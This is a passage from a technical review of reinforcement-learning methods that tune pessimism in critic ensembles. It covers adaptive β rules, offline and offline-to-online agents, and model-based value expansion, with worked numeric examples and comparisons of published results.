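Cetin and Celiktutan's Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL) can adjust β after every batch instead of once per episode. It subtracts β times the average gap between pairs of critics from the critics' mean estimate, so β = 0.5 has the same effect as taking the minimum of two critics.

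GPL assumes that the critics' value estimates for stored actions, which mostly came from older versions of the actor, are correct on average. The targets use actions chosen by the current actor, and actors tend to choose actions that the critics overestimate. If predictions for the stored actions average 100 and their targets average 102, GPL treats the difference of 2 as overestimation and raises β. If the targets average 97, it lowers β.

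This estimate needs no extra episodes, but it can be wrong. If the critics have already learned values that are too high, their predictions agree with the targets and β stops changing. If the actor has improved, the targets should be higher than the old predictions, but GPL raises β anyway. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that the critics can learn early bias in this way. When they started β too far from its eventual range, it changed slowly and often had not settled by the end of training. In their measurements, GPL still kept the bias much closer to zero than either of two fixed penalties did.

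GPL learned quickly in the 2023 tests with ten critics and 20 updates per step. After 100,000 steps on Humanoid, the hardest task, its average return over five runs was 5,155, compared with 1,460 for REDQ. On Ant the figures were 4,933 and 3,160. With only two critics, GPL learned nothing useful on Humanoid, although on Walker2d it did about as well with two as with 20.

Much of the benefit came from finding the right level of pessimism for each task. Cetin and Celiktutan averaged the final β from each task's best runs, which gave 0.34 on Walker2d, 0.53 on Ant and 0.86 on Humanoid, and trained new agents with β fixed at these values. The new agents' final returns came close to GPL's on Walker2d and Humanoid, though GPL was still the best overall. Someone working on a single task could therefore get much of the gain by testing a few fixed values.

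They also replaced GPL's update with TOP's bandit. The bandit matched GPL on Humanoid but did much worse on Ant and Walker2d. This comparison may be unfair to TOP. They had the bandit choose between the values 0 and √2 and state that these match TOP's penalties, but by the two papers' formulas, √2 deducts twice as much as TOP does. For the side street that two critics value at 14 and 8, TOP's pessimistic setting gives 6.76 and this version gives 2.5. Unless √2 is a misprint, the bandit could choose only between no penalty and one that was far too large.

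### Holding back some of the data

Tuning β on the same transitions that train the critics risks overfitting, because the critics already fit those targets closely. In 2024, *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* introduced Validation Pessimism Learning (VPL), which sets aside one transition in 32 and uses these only to adjust β. VPL chooses β to minimise the squared difference between the critics' average prediction and the target, so it shares GPL's assumption that the critics' estimates are accurate for stored actions.

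Because VPL squares the difference, it weights each transition's error by how much the critics disagree there. Suppose the target is 4 too high on one transition, where the critics differ by a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2 too low on another, where they differ by 3. The average error is +1, so GPL's rule would raise β. VPL's weighted sum is 4 × 0.1 − 2 × 3 = −5.6, so it lowers β. Lowering β makes sense because raising it would barely reduce the first error and would make the second much worse.

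On 20 locomotion and manipulation tasks with ten runs each, adding VPL to SAC raised performance by 48% at two updates per step and by 27% at 16 updates per step with regular resets. SAC with VPL also had the lowest measured bias and the least overfitting of the methods compared, which included TOP and GPL.

Most of this improvement came from the squared loss, even when the agent computed it on ordinary training data, so the held-out data contributed little. On four tasks, agents that set transitions aside without using them eventually caught up with ordinary SAC, unless they set aside half of their data. They lagged early on, so the method is poorly suited to training runs shorter than about 250,000 steps.

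The comparison with GPL is weaker than it looks. All the agents had two critics, the number with which GPL had failed on Humanoid. The search for a good learning rate for β covered 0.00005 to 0.05, which excludes the 0.1 that Cetin and Celiktutan used.

The two papers also report different results with the squared loss. Cetin and Celiktutan had tried the same loss, at least as printed, on training data and found it unstable and worse than GPL's rule on every task. The learning rate may explain the difference, since VPL used 0.00005. A designer who tries the squared loss should start with a very small learning rate.

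It is less clear how much an adaptive β adds to a normalised critic. VPL's tests used small critics without layer normalisation. Nauman and colleagues' comparison of 64 agents included two rules that adjust β, but the results still favoured no correction to the target. However, Cetin and Celiktutan tested GPL on simulated robots using critics with both layer and spectral normalisation, and adjusting β beat fixed values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Those fixed values were all pessimistic, so a designer with normalised critics should also compare an adaptive β with the plain average.

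### Newer rules from 2025 and 2026

*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (AEA) learns separate weights for the critics' target and the actor's objective, which Tasdighi and colleagues had set by hand. For each stored transition, AEA checks whether the actor's estimate for the stored action is above or below the target. If it is above the target for most of the batch, AEA makes the target slightly more optimistic and the actor's estimate slightly less optimistic. Otherwise it does the reverse. AEA ignores the size of each difference, so a few extreme predictions cannot distort the weights. But it compares only its own estimates with each other, and both can be wrong.

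AEA is proven to converge to a single solution for the critics and weights, at which the bias disappears as the ensemble grows. The proof requires the target's weight to stay within a narrow range, between about −0.009 and 0.009 for ten critics and γ = 0.99. Taking the minimum of two critics corresponds to a weight of −0.5, so the proof covers almost none of the pessimism that agents normally use.

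The experimental results are more useful. With ten critics and 20 updates per step, AEA beat REDQ on ten of 14 tasks after 300,000 steps. Many of the differences were small, such as 856 against 847 on Quadruped Run, but on Hopper Stand AEA scored 935 and REDQ 109. With two critics and one update per step, AEA did about as well as existing methods. The main comparison left out TOP, GPL and VPL, so it does not show which adaptive rule is best.

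The target's weight became negative in these runs, while the actor's usually stayed neutral or became optimistic. Tasdighi and colleagues had found that some pessimism worked best for the actor on three of five robots. The two findings are compatible if AEA's weights settle at values that make the internal estimates agree rather than values that give the highest returns.

*Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) adds pessimism instead. Its rule, Ensemble Std, takes the minimum of the critics and subtracts α times their standard deviation, with α fixed during training. With two critics and the population standard deviation, this is the same as setting β to 1 + α.

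With α = 0.2, Ensemble Std improved TD3 by 18.5% and SAC by 18.8% on average over six simulated robots. Soffair and Katz tried four values of α from 0.1 to 1, and the average gain was positive for each. However, they report the best score of each of their five runs, which hides any later collapse. Their actor can also learn from the average of the critics, whereas SAC's uses the minimum, so part of the gain over SAC may come from a less cautious actor.

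Every rule so far multiplies the critics' disagreement by a weight β, so no value of β can correct an error that all the critics share. CARE-VI keeps its fixed minimum of uncertainty for this case.

### What the adjustments cost

Adjusting the pessimism rarely adds much computing time. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* timed three of the rules on top of SAC with two critics, and none added more than 4%. These timings don't include the extra computation for a larger ensemble, which GPL needs on hard tasks.

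| Method | What changes the pessimism | Data it gives up | Extra running time | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP | Change in return between episodes | None | 0.1–0.3% | List of β values, bandit step size, scale of returns |
| GPL | Average TD error on stored data | None | 0.3–0.5% | Starting β, learning rate |
| VPL | Squared TD error on held-out data | 1 transition in 32 | 3.5–3.8% | Starting β, learning rate, share held out |
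| AEA | Whether most targets lie above the actor's estimates | None | Negligible, by its own account | Two starting weights, step size |
| Ensemble Std | Disagreement only, with a fixed weight | None | Negligible, by its own account | α |

The larger drawback is that each method replaces the choice of β with new settings that can also be chosen badly. In tests on four tasks, VPL was the least sensitive to its learning rate. GPL's learning rate is harder to transfer between tasks because GPL's signal grows with the size of the rewards.

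### Whether zero bias is the right goal

GPL, VPL and AEA are designed to make the target unbiased, on the premise that accurate values lead to the best policy. TOP is designed to raise returns directly, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best level of optimism differs between tasks and during training. This does not refute the premise, because removing the bias may also require a different β in each case, and they did not measure the bias.

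Comparisons on the same robots show that the best β depends on more than the task. TOP became more optimistic on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper. GPL became more pessimistic than the minimum on the same Humanoid task, but it used ten critics and 20 updates per step, while TOP used two critics and one update. On the DeepMind versions of these robots, *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* found that a pessimistic agent was better for Humanoid and an optimistic one for Hopper, the reverse of TOP's pattern. A β that worked in a published agent may therefore be wrong for the same robot if the designer changes the ensemble or the update ratio.

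GPL's own experiments provide better evidence against the premise. Cetin and Celiktutan tested a version that keeps the target as unbiased as before but makes the actor more optimistic early in training. It subtracts from β in the actor's objective an amount that falls from 0.5 to zero over 500,000 steps. On 12 image-based tasks, the average score rose from 720 to 744, with the clearest gain on Walker Run, from 618 to 782. The change made little difference on three tasks without images, which they attribute to exploration being easier there. An unbiased estimate is thus a reasonable aim for the target, but an actor that still has to find the reward may learn more from an optimistic one.

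Returns over several random seeds are therefore a better criterion for choosing β than the mean error. Measuring the bias is more useful for explaining a bad result, because it shows whether β is worth changing and in which direction.

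## Learning from fixed data and then returning to interaction

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as a log of past robot runs. It cannot try the actions it overrates and correct its estimates, as an online agent soon does, so the errors persist until someone deploys the policy. Cautious value estimates are therefore more useful with fixed data. If the agent later returns to the environment, the same caution slows its learning, and the designer has to decide how far to relax it.

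### Why fixed data favours caution

Suppose an agent has to choose one action. For each action a it has an estimate Q̂(a) of the true value Q(a), and a margin Γ(a) that the estimate's error does not exceed. A cautious agent picks the action with the highest lower bound, Q̂(a) − Γ(a). If it picks a when a* is really the best action, then

Q(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The outer steps hold because the errors stay within their margins, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred a. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(a*), however uncertain the other actions are. The same reasoning gives limits on the loss of an agent that uses the plain estimate or the upper bound.

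| The agent picks the action with the highest | Most it can lose |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2Γ(a*) |
| Estimate | Γ(a*) + Γ(a) |
| Upper bound | 2Γ(a) |

The lower bound needs data only on the best action. A log from a competent operator may well provide that, but no log covers every bad action. The other two rules also need a small margin for whichever action the agent chooses, and under both, the agent tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high.

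Interaction reverses the advantage, because Γ(a) shrinks whenever the agent takes a, while an agent that follows the lower bound may never take a*.

Jin, Yang and Wang proved in 2021 that the argument for the lower bound extends to sequences of decisions, for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) restates their result that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The paper describes this limit as the best any method can achieve on such problems. In a lookup table, the margin for an action is roughly proportional to one over the square root of its number of samples, so an action with 100 samples has about a tenth of the margin of an action with one.

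The guarantee requires margins that bound the error at every state and action. Taking the minimum of several deep critics does not ensure this, because all of them can overestimate the value at once. Theory therefore supports cautious estimates when learning from fixed data, but it does not show that an ensemble's minimum is cautious enough.

### The minimum of many critics as the only safeguard

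In 2021, An and colleagues tested whether the minimum could protect an offline agent by itself. Their method, SAC-N, is ordinary SAC with the minimum taken over N critics instead of two, and it has no rule that keeps the policy near the data. It worked, but it needed 500 critics on the hopping robot because the critics' slopes were too similar.

Taking the minimum does not keep the actor near the data when the critics' slopes are similar. Suppose two critics both assign a value of 10 to a stored action, and their predictions rise by 2 and 1.6 per unit as the action moves in some direction. Half a unit away, they predict 11 and 10.8. The minimum is 10.8, which is above 10, so the actor moves away from the data. If the slopes are 2 and −2 instead, the predictions half a unit away in either direction are 11 and 9. The minimum falls to 9 both ways, so the actor stays at the stored action.

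For an action that consists of d numbers, the lowest prediction can fall in every direction only if there are at least d + 1 critics with suitably spread slopes. For a hopping robot with three motors, four critics could in principle be enough. Randomly initialised critics rarely have slopes spread this well, so SAC-N uses a large number of them.

EDAC, the second method from the same work, penalises the average alignment between pairs of critics' slopes at the stored actions, which pushes the slopes apart. Even a tenth of 500 critics is far more than online agents use. Later work criticised both methods for training every critic towards one shared minimum.

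### Separate penalties for familiar and unfamiliar actions

Bai and colleagues' 2022 method, PBRL, trains its critics directly on actions missing from the data. It normally uses ten critics, though six or eight gave similar final scores. It measures disagreement by the standard deviation U of the critics' predictions and trains each critic Q_k on two kinds of target.

For an action in the dataset, the target is

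r + γ(Q_k(s′, a′) − 0.01 U(s′, a′)).

For each stored state, PBRL also draws ten actions from the current policy. The dataset contains no reward or next state for these, so the target is the critic's own prediction, lowered according to the disagreement:

Q_k(s, a) − β U(s, a).

Here β starts at 5 and falls to 0.2 during training. If the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the second target is 10 below the critic's prediction at the start and 0.4 below it at the end. The same disagreement lowers the first target by only 0.02γ. The critics tend to agree near the data, so the second penalty is close to zero there and the policy can still choose actions slightly different from the stored ones.

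Nearly all of the protection came from the second target. Without the extra actions, PBRL performed poorly, and adding only two per state helped considerably. The best β depended on the dataset. When a single policy had collected the data, a constant β of 1 worked best. When the data came from many stages of an agent's training, and so covered more actions, 0.1 or 0.01 did reasonably well. Bai and colleagues chose the falling schedule because it worked in both cases. They also tried a target of zero for every unfamiliar action, but this pulled the values of familiar actions towards zero too.

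PBRL scored an average of 74.4 across 15 datasets from three simulated robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The two best earlier methods in the comparison scored about 67.5. One was CQL, which lowers the predictions for the policy's actions relative to those for the stored actions, regardless of how much the critics' predictions differ. PBRL's advantage came mostly from mixed-quality data. On expert data, it did no better than a method that simply penalises the actor for departing from the stored actions.

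PBRL's actor maximises the minimum of the ten critics' estimates. Bai and colleagues compared this with maximising their average or their maximum, and the minimum worked best. The average did reasonably well but could be unstable on the more varied data, and the maximum did worse in both tests. Only the actor's objective changed between versions. The critics' targets were pessimistic in all of them, which may be why averaging did so little harm, and the test does not show that an offline agent could average in its targets too.

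The online findings about normalisation may not carry over to fixed data. In the same study, Bai and colleagues replaced the penalty on unfamiliar actions with weight regularisation, spectral normalisation or low initial values, and none was an adequate substitute. With spectral normalisation or low initial values, agents trained on the more varied data scored some points early on, but their performance soon fell. The study did not test layer normalisation, so whether it could replace the penalty remains an open question.

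### How a shared pessimistic target can turn optimistic

When all critics train towards the same pessimistic target, lowering that target can raise their predictions elsewhere. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proved that this can turn the intended penalty into a bonus.

The effect appears with as few as two transitions. Suppose the critics are linear in some features of the state and action, every reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the agent uses the mean minus one standard deviation. The dataset contains the state-action pairs A and B. Under the policy, the next pair is A′ after A and B′ after B.

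- B′ has nothing in common with the data, so each critic keeps its random starting prediction there. These predictions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- A′ has almost exactly the opposite features of B. Each critic therefore predicts the negative of its value for B, plus a small random part with a standard deviation of 0.1.

With a shared target, training goes as follows:

1. The pessimistic value of B′ is 0 − 1 = −1.
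2. The target for B is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and every critic learns it.
3. At A′, every critic now predicts 0.9 plus its own small random part. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1.
4. The "pessimistic" value of A′ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Without pessimism, the mean prediction at A′ would have been 0. The penalty raised the value by 0.8, and the target for A passes this increase on to earlier decisions.

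Now suppose each critic trains towards a target built from its own prediction. A critic that initially predicts u at B′ learns 0.9u for B and predicts −0.9u at A′, plus its small random part. Across critics, the predictions at A′ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.91. The pessimistic value is −0.91, which correctly reflects that the value of A′ depends on an unknown.

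The general theorem covers infinitely wide networks that differ only in their starting weights. In both schemes, the estimate equals the value without pessimism minus a penalty. With independent targets, the uncertainty passes back through the transitions before the agent takes the standard deviation, so the penalty cannot be negative. With a shared target, the agent takes the standard deviation at each step and then combines the results with weights that describe how the critics generalise. Some of those weights can be negative, like the −1 that links A′ to B, so this penalty can be negative.

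To test whether this happens only in specially built examples, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics and 25 transitions each. After they excluded problems in which learning could diverge, 221 had at least one state-action pair that received a bonus instead of a penalty. The transitions were pure noise, so this count is weak evidence of how often a robot's critics would do the same. In another toy problem, where the agent moves along a line, shared targets gave lower bounds that seemed good.

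### Shared targets can also be too cautious

The order of the two operations matters even when all the weights are positive. Suppose the critics' predictions have a separate, uncorrelated error with standard deviation σ at every step of a long path. A shared target deducts σ at each step, and at γ = 0.99 the deductions add up to

σ(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100σ.

With independent targets, each critic adds up its own errors along the path. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is

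σ√(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 7.1σ.

The shared penalty is 14 times as large, although the uncertainty is the same. If each critic made the same error at every step, the errors would not cancel and the two penalties would be equal. Real critics should fall somewhere between these two cases.

This makes independent targets most attractive for tasks with long paths and rare rewards. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze from one corner to the opposite one and earns a reward only at the goal. The robot follows arbitrary paths in the data, so the agent has to join pieces of different paths.

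Ghasemipour and colleagues developed MSG for such problems. Each critic trains towards a target based on its own prediction, with nothing subtracted. MSG applies pessimism only in the actor's objective, which is the mean of the critics' estimates minus β standard deviations. They set β to 4 or 8, whereas taking the minimum of two critics corresponds to a β of 1. On some datasets MSG also needs a term like CQL's that holds down the values of the policy's actions. The table gives MSG's 2022 results, where a score of 100 means the robot always reaches the goal. IQL is another earlier offline method.

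| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of code so that the critics shared a pessimistic target, the agent failed completely in these mazes. It failed with both 4 and 64 critics, whether the target used the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This is the strongest evidence for independent targets, but it does not show which fault of shared targets was responsible, since either a hidden bonus or an excessive penalty could ruin the policy.

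The evidence for independent targets is weaker on the walking and running robots, and the paper contradicts itself there. According to the main text, a shared minimum with four critics was on par with MSG, but the appendix describes it as much worse. In both, mean minus standard deviation did worse as a shared target than a single critic. With 64 critics, the shared minimum became much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance did not change. This is a reason to use independent targets with large ensembles even outside mazes.

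The comparison with CQL and IQL somewhat favors MSG. Ghasemipour and colleagues picked the best of eight settings for each maze and compared the results with published scores. To pick a setting, they ran each trained policy in the maze for 100 episodes, which a designer with only a fixed dataset cannot do. Without test runs, the designer also cannot measure the critics' bias as an online designer would, and so has to choose β based more on similar tasks.

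Independent critics also slow down training. Using four critics cut the speed to about two thirds of that with a single critic, and using 64 cut it to about a ninth. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need less computation. They were competitive on the simple robots but failed with most settings in the mazes.

### Going back online: five rules compared

An agent trained offline often goes on to learn from new interaction. The pessimism that protected it offline then slows its learning, but removing that pessimism all at once can destroy what the agent has learned. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *ENOTO*, showed both problems with a policy trained by CQL. The agent improved steadily but slowly when they kept CQL's penalty online. When they switched to ordinary SAC instead, the predicted values fluctuated sharply and returns became unstable or fell.

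They then repeated the experiment with ten critics in both phases. The agent trained offline with CQL and the minimum of all ten, then continued online with the minimum but without CQL's penalty. Keeping the minimum, a milder form of caution than the penalty, removed most of the instability, and the agent ended up performing better than one that kept CQL throughout. On one Walker2d dataset, it also chose actions further from the stored ones than CQL did.

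The minimum of ten critics was still slow compared with ordinary online learning, so Zhao and colleagues tested four alternatives for the online targets. They started from the same offline training and ran 250,000 online steps on nine datasets, three each from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with five runs per dataset. The first two alternatives were the plain mean and a random mixture, which weights the ten critics by random positive numbers that add up to one. The other two were the minimum of a random pair, as in REDQ, and the average of the minimum over all 45 pairs.

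The table lists their findings alongside the average amount each rule would deduct if the ten critics' errors were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

| Rule for the online target | Average deduction | HalfCheetah | Hopper and Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of all ten | 1.54σ | Stable but slow | Stable, but slow on Walker2d |
| Minimum of a random pair | 0.56σ | Fast | Good, slightly unstable on one Hopper dataset |
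| Average over all pairs | 0.56σ | Fast | As above, slightly more stable |
| Random mixture | 0 | Excellent | Unstable, with little improvement |
| Mean | 0 | Excellent | Unstable, with little improvement |

Over all nine datasets, the two pairwise rules did best, and the mean and the random mixture did poorly. This is the most direct comparison of the minimum and the average for an agent that returns to interaction. Zhao and colleagues report the results only as learning curves, so the differences are hard to quantify. Averaging over all pairs had a small advantage, but with five runs per dataset this is weak evidence that it is better. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite on Ant and Hopper.

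The amount of pessimism, meaning how much each rule lowers the value estimate, seems to have mattered much more than how the agent mixed the critics. The random mixture changes from update to update but equals the mean on average, and it failed on the same robots as the mean. The two pairwise rules lower the estimate by the same amount on average, and they behaved almost alike.

As with TD3 and TQC, agents on HalfCheetah needed no pessimism. Ordinary SAC, without the larger ensemble, did best there after the switch to interaction. Hopper and Walker2d can fall over, and Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that agents on these two robots benefit from staying close to the data. If an overrated action makes the robot fall, the episode ends and the agent collects little useful experience.

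The size of the jump in values when the agent switches rules may matter as well as the rule itself. An agent that changes from the minimum of ten to the mean stops deducting 1.54σ from every target. If σ stayed the same, bootstrapping would raise its values by up to 99 × 1.54σ, or about 152σ, at γ = 0.99, compared with 97σ for a change to a pairwise minimum. Real critics share many of their errors, so the true jumps are smaller. But the agent has to relearn its values after either change, and it acts on them while they are still changing unevenly. The comparison did not include a gradual change from one rule to the other, which would avoid the jump.

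The mean failed in ENOTO, but this need not contradict the results for BRO and FastSAC, which did better with averaging. Both agents had normalised critics and learned online from the start. In ENOTO, Zhao and colleagues kept standard SAC and CQL settings apart from the number of critics, and their agent had just trained for a million updates on a pessimistic target. No result here shows how a normalised critic would perform if it switched to the mean after offline training.

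The agent improved faster when its online store of experience started empty than when it was filled with the old dataset. Zhao and colleagues also added three exploration methods to the average over all pairs. SUNRISE gave the highest overall return and became part of the final method. OAC was best on Hopper but slow to improve on the other two robots. Even the final method had trouble with one Hopper dataset that mixed medium and expert data. Most methods lost performance on this dataset after the switch to online training, and only one, which calibrates its values during offline training, maintained its performance.

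### A study that kept the full minimum

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, disagree that the rule needs to change when interaction begins. They cite the random pair but report that the minimum of the whole ensemble is sufficient online. Their method, RO2O, uses this minimum before and after the switch, for both the critics' targets and the actor. They consider this an advantage over ENOTO because the designer doesn't have to modify the learning objective.

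Part of the disagreement is about what counts as good enough. Zhao and colleagues also found the full minimum stable but rejected it because it was slow, which doesn't contradict the claim that it is "sufficient".

RO2O also smooths the critics. It makes slightly altered copies of each stored state and penalises each critic for large differences between its predictions for the original and the copies. It smooths the policy in the same way. Critics that vary less around the data probably also disagree less there, so the minimum deducts less. If smoothing cut the standard deviation to about a third, the minimum of ten would deduct roughly as much as a pairwise minimum does with unsmoothed critics. The methods in the two studies could then be similarly pessimistic, despite being described differently. However, RO2O keeps a penalty on disagreement about unfamiliar actions, which should make it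 more cautious.

A third explanation is that RO2O avoids the jump in values because its targets follow the same rule throughout. A direct test would run RO2O with pairwise minima, and ENOTO with the full minimum and added smoothing terms. If smoothing explains the difference, ENOTO should no longer be slow with the full minimum.

Wen and colleagues motivate their method, RO2O, with an experiment on HalfCheetah. They trained agents on expert data and then added data from a weaker policy to imitate the shift when interaction begins. All the methods lost performance at first, but RO2O lost less than CQL and IQL and, unlike them, recovered. Because the new data came from another fixed dataset, the experiment tests robustness to unfamiliar data, not exploration. It also compares whole methods, so it cannot show what taking the minimum contributed.

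The two approaches are more similar on mazes. Wen and colleagues use independent targets on AntMaze, where they consider shared targets too pessimistic, and keep the shared minimum for the other robots. For those robots, a designer with standard critics and limited new interaction can reasonably start with a pairwise minimum after switching from fixed data to interaction. If returns drop in the first episodes, returning to the full minimum is safer. If returns rise steadily but slowly on a robot that cannot fall over, the mean is worth trying.

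## Combining predictions from several learned models

A dynamics model is a network that predicts the next state and reward. An agent can use it to extend each stored step with imagined ones, which provides more training data when the log is fixed or a real robot collects data slowly. The models in an ensemble can predict different futures, just as critics can give different value estimates, so the agent again needs an aggregation rule. It can apply this rule at every imagined step or only after a whole imagined trajectory.

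*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes four main ways agents use learned models. Some agents plan their actions in the model, and some adjust the actor by calculating how imagined returns change with its actions. Others use imagined steps to build better value targets or to generate extra training data for an ordinary agent. Most of the evidence on aggregation comes from the last two uses.

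### Many candidates for one target

An ordinary TD target adds one real reward to the critic's prediction for the next state. With a model, the agent can put off consulting the critic. Starting from the real next state, the actor proposes an action, the model predicts a reward and a new state, and the agent repeats this for h steps. The target is then

y_h = r + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γ^h r̂_h + γ^(h+1) Q(ŝ_h, â_h),

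where r̂₁ to r̂_h are predicted rewards, ŝ_h is the state after h imagined steps and â_h is the actor's action there. Setting h = 0 gives the ordinary target. A longer rollout carries a reward back several steps in one update, whereas in Murphy's three-cell example it moved back one cell per episode. But each imagined state is the input for the next prediction, so the model's errors accumulate.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduced STEVE, which trains four dynamics models, four reward functions and four critics. Each dynamics model produces its own trajectory, and every reward function and critic evaluates it. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate values for each rollout length h ≥ 1. For h = 0, the reward and next state are real, so only the four critics' estimates vary.

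An earlier method by Feinberg and colleagues used a single rollout length, which the designer had to tune for each task. It used 10 steps on HalfCheetah and 3 on Walker2d. STEVE combines all lengths up to a limit, so it needs a rule for weighting the lengths as well as one for combining the models' predictions.

### Drawing one model at random

The simplest rule is to pick a model at random for each prediction. MBPO, introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), does this when it generates many short rollouts from states in the agent's real experience. It then trains a SAC agent on the imagined transitions. Picking a model uniformly at random at each step is still common practice in 2026, according to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*.

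Choosing a model at random at each step has nearly the same effect as averaging across the models, because a critic that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets, and each model contributes equally to those targets. Random choice adds some noise but requires only one model's prediction per step. MBPO's SAC agent still takes the minimum of its two critics, so its value estimates are pessimistic when the critics disagree but neutral to disagreement between the models.

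The agent should average values rather than predicted states. Suppose one model predicts that a robot will pass a post on the left and another predicts that it will pass on the right. The average of these positions is inside the post, although neither model predicts a collision. Choosing a model at random for each prediction avoids this problem because each predicted state comes from a single model.

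Choosing among the models at random limits how much the actor can gain from one model's mistake. If nine models correctly predict that an action leads to a state worth 100 and the tenth predicts one worth 200, the critic learns a value of about 110. If the actor were trained only in the tenth model, the value would be 100 too high. Random choice gives no protection if all ten models make the same mistake.

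A designer who copies MBPO from its description may miss part of this protection. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MBPO's code trains a full set of models but uses only the most accurate ones for rollouts, an undocumented feature.

### Minimum per step or per trajectory

Suppose model A predicts rewards of 1 and then 0 for a sequence of two actions, while model B predicts 0 and then 1. Without discounting, the totals are:

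| Rule | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A throughout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minimum at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum at every step | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If one model predicts rewards of 1 and then 0, and another predicts 0 and then 1, both predict a total of 1. The minimum and the average of the two totals are therefore also 1. Taking the minimum at each step instead gives a total of 0, which neither model predicts. The sum of the per-step minima can never exceed the smallest total, and the gap can grow with the length of the rollout. If the same pattern continued for 100 steps, each model would predict a total of 50, but the per-step minima would still sum to 0. Training critics on a shared pessimistic target has the same problem.

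Drawing a random model at each step leaves the average return at 1 but makes the returns vary. The four equally likely sequences, AA, AB, BA and BB, have returns of 1, 2, 0 and 1, while every rollout that keeps one model has a return of 1. An agent that uses the spread of its rollouts to measure uncertainty would therefore measure some uncertainty here, even though both models predict the same return. Such an agent should keep one model for each whole rollout.

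Taking the minimum at every step is sometimes justified because a network can be accurate in some states and wrong in others. The real environment may match model B at the first step and model A at the second. The true total would then be 0, and only the per-step minimum allows for that. Guarding against such combinations requires a deduction that grows with the length of the task. Taking the worst case over whole models is less cautious, and a later section describes formal guarantees that rely on it.

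### STEVE and inverse-variance weights

STEVE averages the candidates for each rollout length and then takes a weighted average over the lengths. Buckman and colleagues derived the weights from the expected squared error of the final target, which is its squared bias plus its variance. If the candidates for different lengths are independent, the variance is

w₀² Var(y₀) + w₁² Var(y₁) + … + w_H² Var(y_H),

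where the weights w add up to 1 and H is the longest rollout. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one length to another must bring no gain, so w_h Var(y_h) has to be the same for every h. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/Var(y_h), and STEVE estimates these variances from the ensemble.

| Rollout length | Average value | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4 | 1/6 |
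| 1 | 46 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 1/6 |

With these illustrative numbers, the target is 45.7. Disagreement reduces a candidate's weight without lowering its value, so STEVE averages the candidates and has no built-in pessimism.

The derivation leaves out the bias because Buckman and colleagues could not find a reliable way to estimate it. This is a problem when the models share an error. If all four fail to predict the robot's fall at the third step, their three-step values will be too high but close together, so STEVE will give them a large weight. The weights are reliable only to the extent that disagreement indicates error, and the two were almost unrelated under random actions in the 2026 measurements described earlier.

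Buckman and colleagues first tested STEVE in 2018 on a chain of 100 states in which the agent can only move forward. With a perfect model, both STEVE and the fixed-length method learned the values with a fifth of the samples that ordinary TD learning needed. They then made the model jump to a random state 10% of the time. The fixed-length method diverged, but STEVE still learned the correct values about twice as fast as TD learning.

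On simulated robots, they added STEVE to DDPG and ran each method four times. STEVE matched or beat DDPG and the fixed-length method on every task. On the four hardest tasks, which included three humanoids, it was the only method to learn much within 5 million frames. They also tried weighting all rollout lengths equally, or decreasing the weights geometrically with length, with only two runs per variant. These variants improved quickly at first, but plain DDPG later overtook them.

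It is less clear how much of the gain came from the models. On Humanoid, the most complex task, STEVE moved almost all of its weight to h = 0 early in training. Its target was then close to the average of four ordinary TD targets, while the DDPG baseline had one critic. Buckman and colleagues do not describe a DDPG variant with four averaged critics and no model, so averaging the critics may explain part of the improvement. On most other tasks, about half of the weight stayed on the rollouts.

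### Pessimism for fixed data

STEVE's rule often fails when the agent cannot collect new data. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, tested STEVE on 18 offline datasets from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. It failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of them, and on one Hopper dataset the predicted values diverged.

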